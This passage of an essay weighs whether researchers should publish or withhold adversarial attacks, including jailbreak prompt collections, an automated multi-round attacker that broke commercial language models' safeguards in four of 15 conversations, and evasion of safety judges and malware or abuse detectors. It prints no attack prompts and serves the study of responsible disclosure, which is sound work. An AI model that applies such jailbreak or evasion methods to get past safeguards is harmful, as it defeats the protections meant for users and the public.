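Attacks on classifiers fall somewhere between software flaws and faked voices in how well they can be fixed. Google could replace Gmail's router for every user at once, as with a software patch, but the new router still made some errors under attack. A car maker may have to bring cars into a garage to update them, which is closer to the problem with locks. The case for publishing an attack is therefore stronger for a mail filter than for a car's sign reader, even if both attacks use the same mathematics.

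### The case for full publication

The best practical argument for releasing code is that withholding it would delay defenders who need it for testing more than it would delay attackers. Lent and colleagues write that criminals will always make time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are busy with alerts and incidents. Of the 80 papers on language-model security they examined, 36% were functionally closed-source, meaning they offered no code, a broken link or an empty repository. Readers of those papers learned the idea for an attack but got no tool for testing their own systems.

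This argument holds only if attackers want the method enough to rebuild it. A state-backed group may, but a phisher who does well by blurring logos is probably more likely to run a finished program than to spend weeks rebuilding a gradient attack. A researcher can send code to defenders privately, as the Gmail team does for universities, but that helps only defenders who know about the work, ask for the code and have their request approved. A small company with a mail filter might fail at any of these steps.

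Publication can also expose weak defences. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* defends its release by arguing that some services rely on "security through obscurity", returning only a label and hiding the scores. Lent and colleagues add that secrecy is hard to maintain and creates a false sense of security. However, a researcher can show that a service is weak by publishing a measured success rate without releasing the code that produced it.

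When an attack paper withholds material, readers have to trust its measurements, which can contain mistakes just as those in defence papers can. Tramèr and colleagues offered their material to the designers of the defences they broke. Without it, the designers would have had to rebuild each attack, and if a rebuilt attack failed, the reason might only have been that they had rebuilt it badly.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for publishing JailbreakBench, an open collection of jailbreak prompts for language models. Most code for producing jailbreaks is already public, so on this view the collection gives malicious users nothing new. Developers can train their models on the prompts, and well-understood threats are easier to defend against than secret ones.

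The collection helps attackers even if they could have produced every prompt with public code, because it saves them the work of producing the prompts and finding out which ones succeed. It also helps developers, but they would get most of that benefit from a private copy.

### The case for restriction

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made the opposite decision about similar material in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested how well language models withstand known jailbreaks. It invented no new jailbreaks, but it doesn't reveal which ones it used.

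Maple and colleagues' main argument is that researchers can release withheld material later but can't recall what they have published. They therefore treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not the typical harm. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, and whether the material had a lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers lacked information or physical resources.

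One reply is that delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if malware gets past a company's defenses because its engineers never received the test that would have exposed the weakness. Judging by the worst case also makes more sense for weapons that could kill thousands of people than for an attack on an ad blocker. Missing knowledge may be the main obstacle to building such weapons. Even the worst realistic harm from an attack on an ad blocker is modest, so the same questions would justify much less secrecy.

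Maple and colleagues also worry about models that anyone can download, because no company can repair every copy. This makes publishing an attack more dangerous, but withholding the attack also protects less, because attackers who have the model can compute gradients and look for their own attacks.

Another reason to withhold a benchmark's prompts is that developers can train on public prompts and raise their scores without making their models much safer. JailbreakBench, however, treats training on its prompts as a benefit. Both views are reasonable, because developers need examples to repair a model and testers need examples the model wasn't trained on.

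A researcher can share some attack examples to help engineers repair a system and withhold the rest to test the repair. An MLCommons safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private test set. Someone who found 200 image borders that fool a gun-detection filter could give its engineers 100 for training and keep the other 100 for testing.

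Some researchers publish the code but add legal conditions. *DroidBreaker* (2026) released an attack on machine learning detectors of Android malware under a licence that prohibits harmful uses, and added disclaimers and guidelines. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* also promises a responsible-use licence. A licence might discourage a legitimate company from selling the code as an evasion service, but someone who already writes malware has little reason to obey it.

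### Three arrangements from 2026

Two other projects made different choices about what to withhold. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an automated attacker to test three commercial language models over conversations of up to ten rounds. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that helps websites find harmful image generators among the models users upload.

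| | Maple and colleagues | Owiredu-Ashley | Suriyakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Overall grade for each model, pooled results, scoring rules and error rates | Code, conversation logs and scores, without the attack prompts | Method and test results |
| Withheld | Choice of attacks, prompts, code and detailed results for each model | Attack prompts and two of the five test objectives | Names and sources of the harmful models |
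| Access to more | Authorised auditors and researchers | Researchers who ask him | None offered; authorised organisations keep the models |
| Reporting flaws | Notice to model providers under a standing policy | No notice to the three companies | Outsiders asked to report flaws in the tool privately |

#### The MLCommons benchmark

Across eight models in the MLCommons benchmark, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Readers can compare the models' overall grades but can't find out which kind of harmful request each model handles worst.

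This restriction is partly about accuracy. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that deal with such abuse. Maple and colleagues expect to publish these results in future, but only with margins of error, which they can't yet calculate properly. The current test has only 24 basic prompts for each category of harm. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models.

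The paper is less clear about what developers receive. It recommends controlled access to detailed evidence for "affected organizations", but then advises telling developers only in general terms how a model failed and withholding the test material from them. Withholding the material protects the test but makes repair harder, because engineers usually need examples to reproduce a failure.

The published error rates show why outside checks matter. The automated judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If those rates applied to every answer, the judges would flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, even if all of them were safe. Yet the benchmark reports an unsafe-answer rate of only 18.65% under attack. The answers used to measure the judges' errors may have been unusually hard to classify, but a reader would need the withheld records to check.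 Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise.

Authorised reviewers can examine those records, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. Such review is a reasonable substitute for publication if the reviewers are independent, although MLCommons controls access.

#### ADVERSA

Owiredu-Ashley's attacker broke through the safeguards in four of 15 conversations. He withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help malicious users. He didn't notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because he had found no new technical flaw and other researchers had already described the general methods.

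These two decisions don't fit together well. If the exact wording would help an attacker who already knows the general methods, it would probably help the companies' engineers too. He could easily have sent it to all three companies privately.

The paper also lists the attacker model among its releases. Owiredu-Ashley trained this model to write such prompts, so withholding the ones it wrote offers little protection if anyone can download the model. It may be more useful to distinguish a record of past attacks from a tool that produces new ones, and the tool deserves more caution.

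#### The tool for auditing harmful models

Suriyakumar and colleagues built a security-critical classifier that examines small add-on files used to specialise an image generator, and flags those trained on child sexual abuse material. It works without generating any images, which matters because even attempting to generate such material is illegal in the United States and some other countries.

The researchers ask anyone who bypasses the tool to report it to them privately, with a description, a working demonstration and any publication plans. They promise to help repair the flaw, and encourage the finder to publish once every current user has the repair. This protects users better than a fixed notice period, but it sets no final date, so one organisation that is slow to update could delay publication for years. A deadline that the finder and the researchers could extend for a stated reason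 would avoid this.

They did publish a weakness in a simpler detector they used for comparison. In a test on adult content, this detector had a 92.0% chance of ranking an adult file above an ordinary one, and manipulating the files reduced that to 83.2%. The manipulation did not affect their own method. Publishing this result put few people at risk and gave others a reason not to adopt the weaker detector.

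Outsiders will find it hard to repeat the main test. It used 18, 34 and 74 harmful add-on files for three image generators, and the tool detected all of them. The researchers never possessed these files and withhold details that could help someone find them. This secrecy is clearly justified, but the samples are small, so another authorised organisation should repeat the test on different files.

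Some material needs to stay secret only until a repair is ready. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of how well AI agents exploit software flaws, withholds its private targets, exploit instructions and patches while disclosure is pending. It publishes anonymised outcomes and acknowledges that withholding the other material makes it harder for other researchers to rerun the tests. Tying secrecy to a pending repair lets outsiders know when to ask for the withheld material.

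### Whether withholding delays misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator, GPT-2, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It planned to release them in stages. Before the end of October, two master's students at Brown University had replicated and published a version, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. The students wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same.

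Their work is good evidence that withholding a model doesn't prevent replication for long. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because the students were skilled and motivated, and a seller of fake reviews may be neither. Withholding the model may have delayed less skilled people until the students published their version. One group's restraint therefore protects the public only until another capable group publishes, which is a good reason to ask what the whole field should do.

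In their road-sign research, Wang and colleagues rebuilt attacks that had no public code, but they had advice from the original researchers, which a criminal would be unlikely to get. Missing code would probably slow an outsider down more than it slowed them, but their work doesn't show by how much.

The Cylance case is little help in judging whether withholding reduces misuse, because criminals may have used the game text unnoticed both before and after Skylight Cyber released the list.

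To test whether withholding code delays misuse, it would be fairer to follow a single attack before and after its code becomes public than to compare attacks with and without public code. Researchers are more likely to withhold code they consider dangerous, so criminals might use those attacks sooner than others even if withholding had delayed them. BlackBerry Cylance, for instance, had the technical details in July 2019, so it could have counted malicious files containing the game text before and after Skylight Cyber released the list on 7 September. A sharp rise after that date would suggest that withholding the list had delayed misuse.
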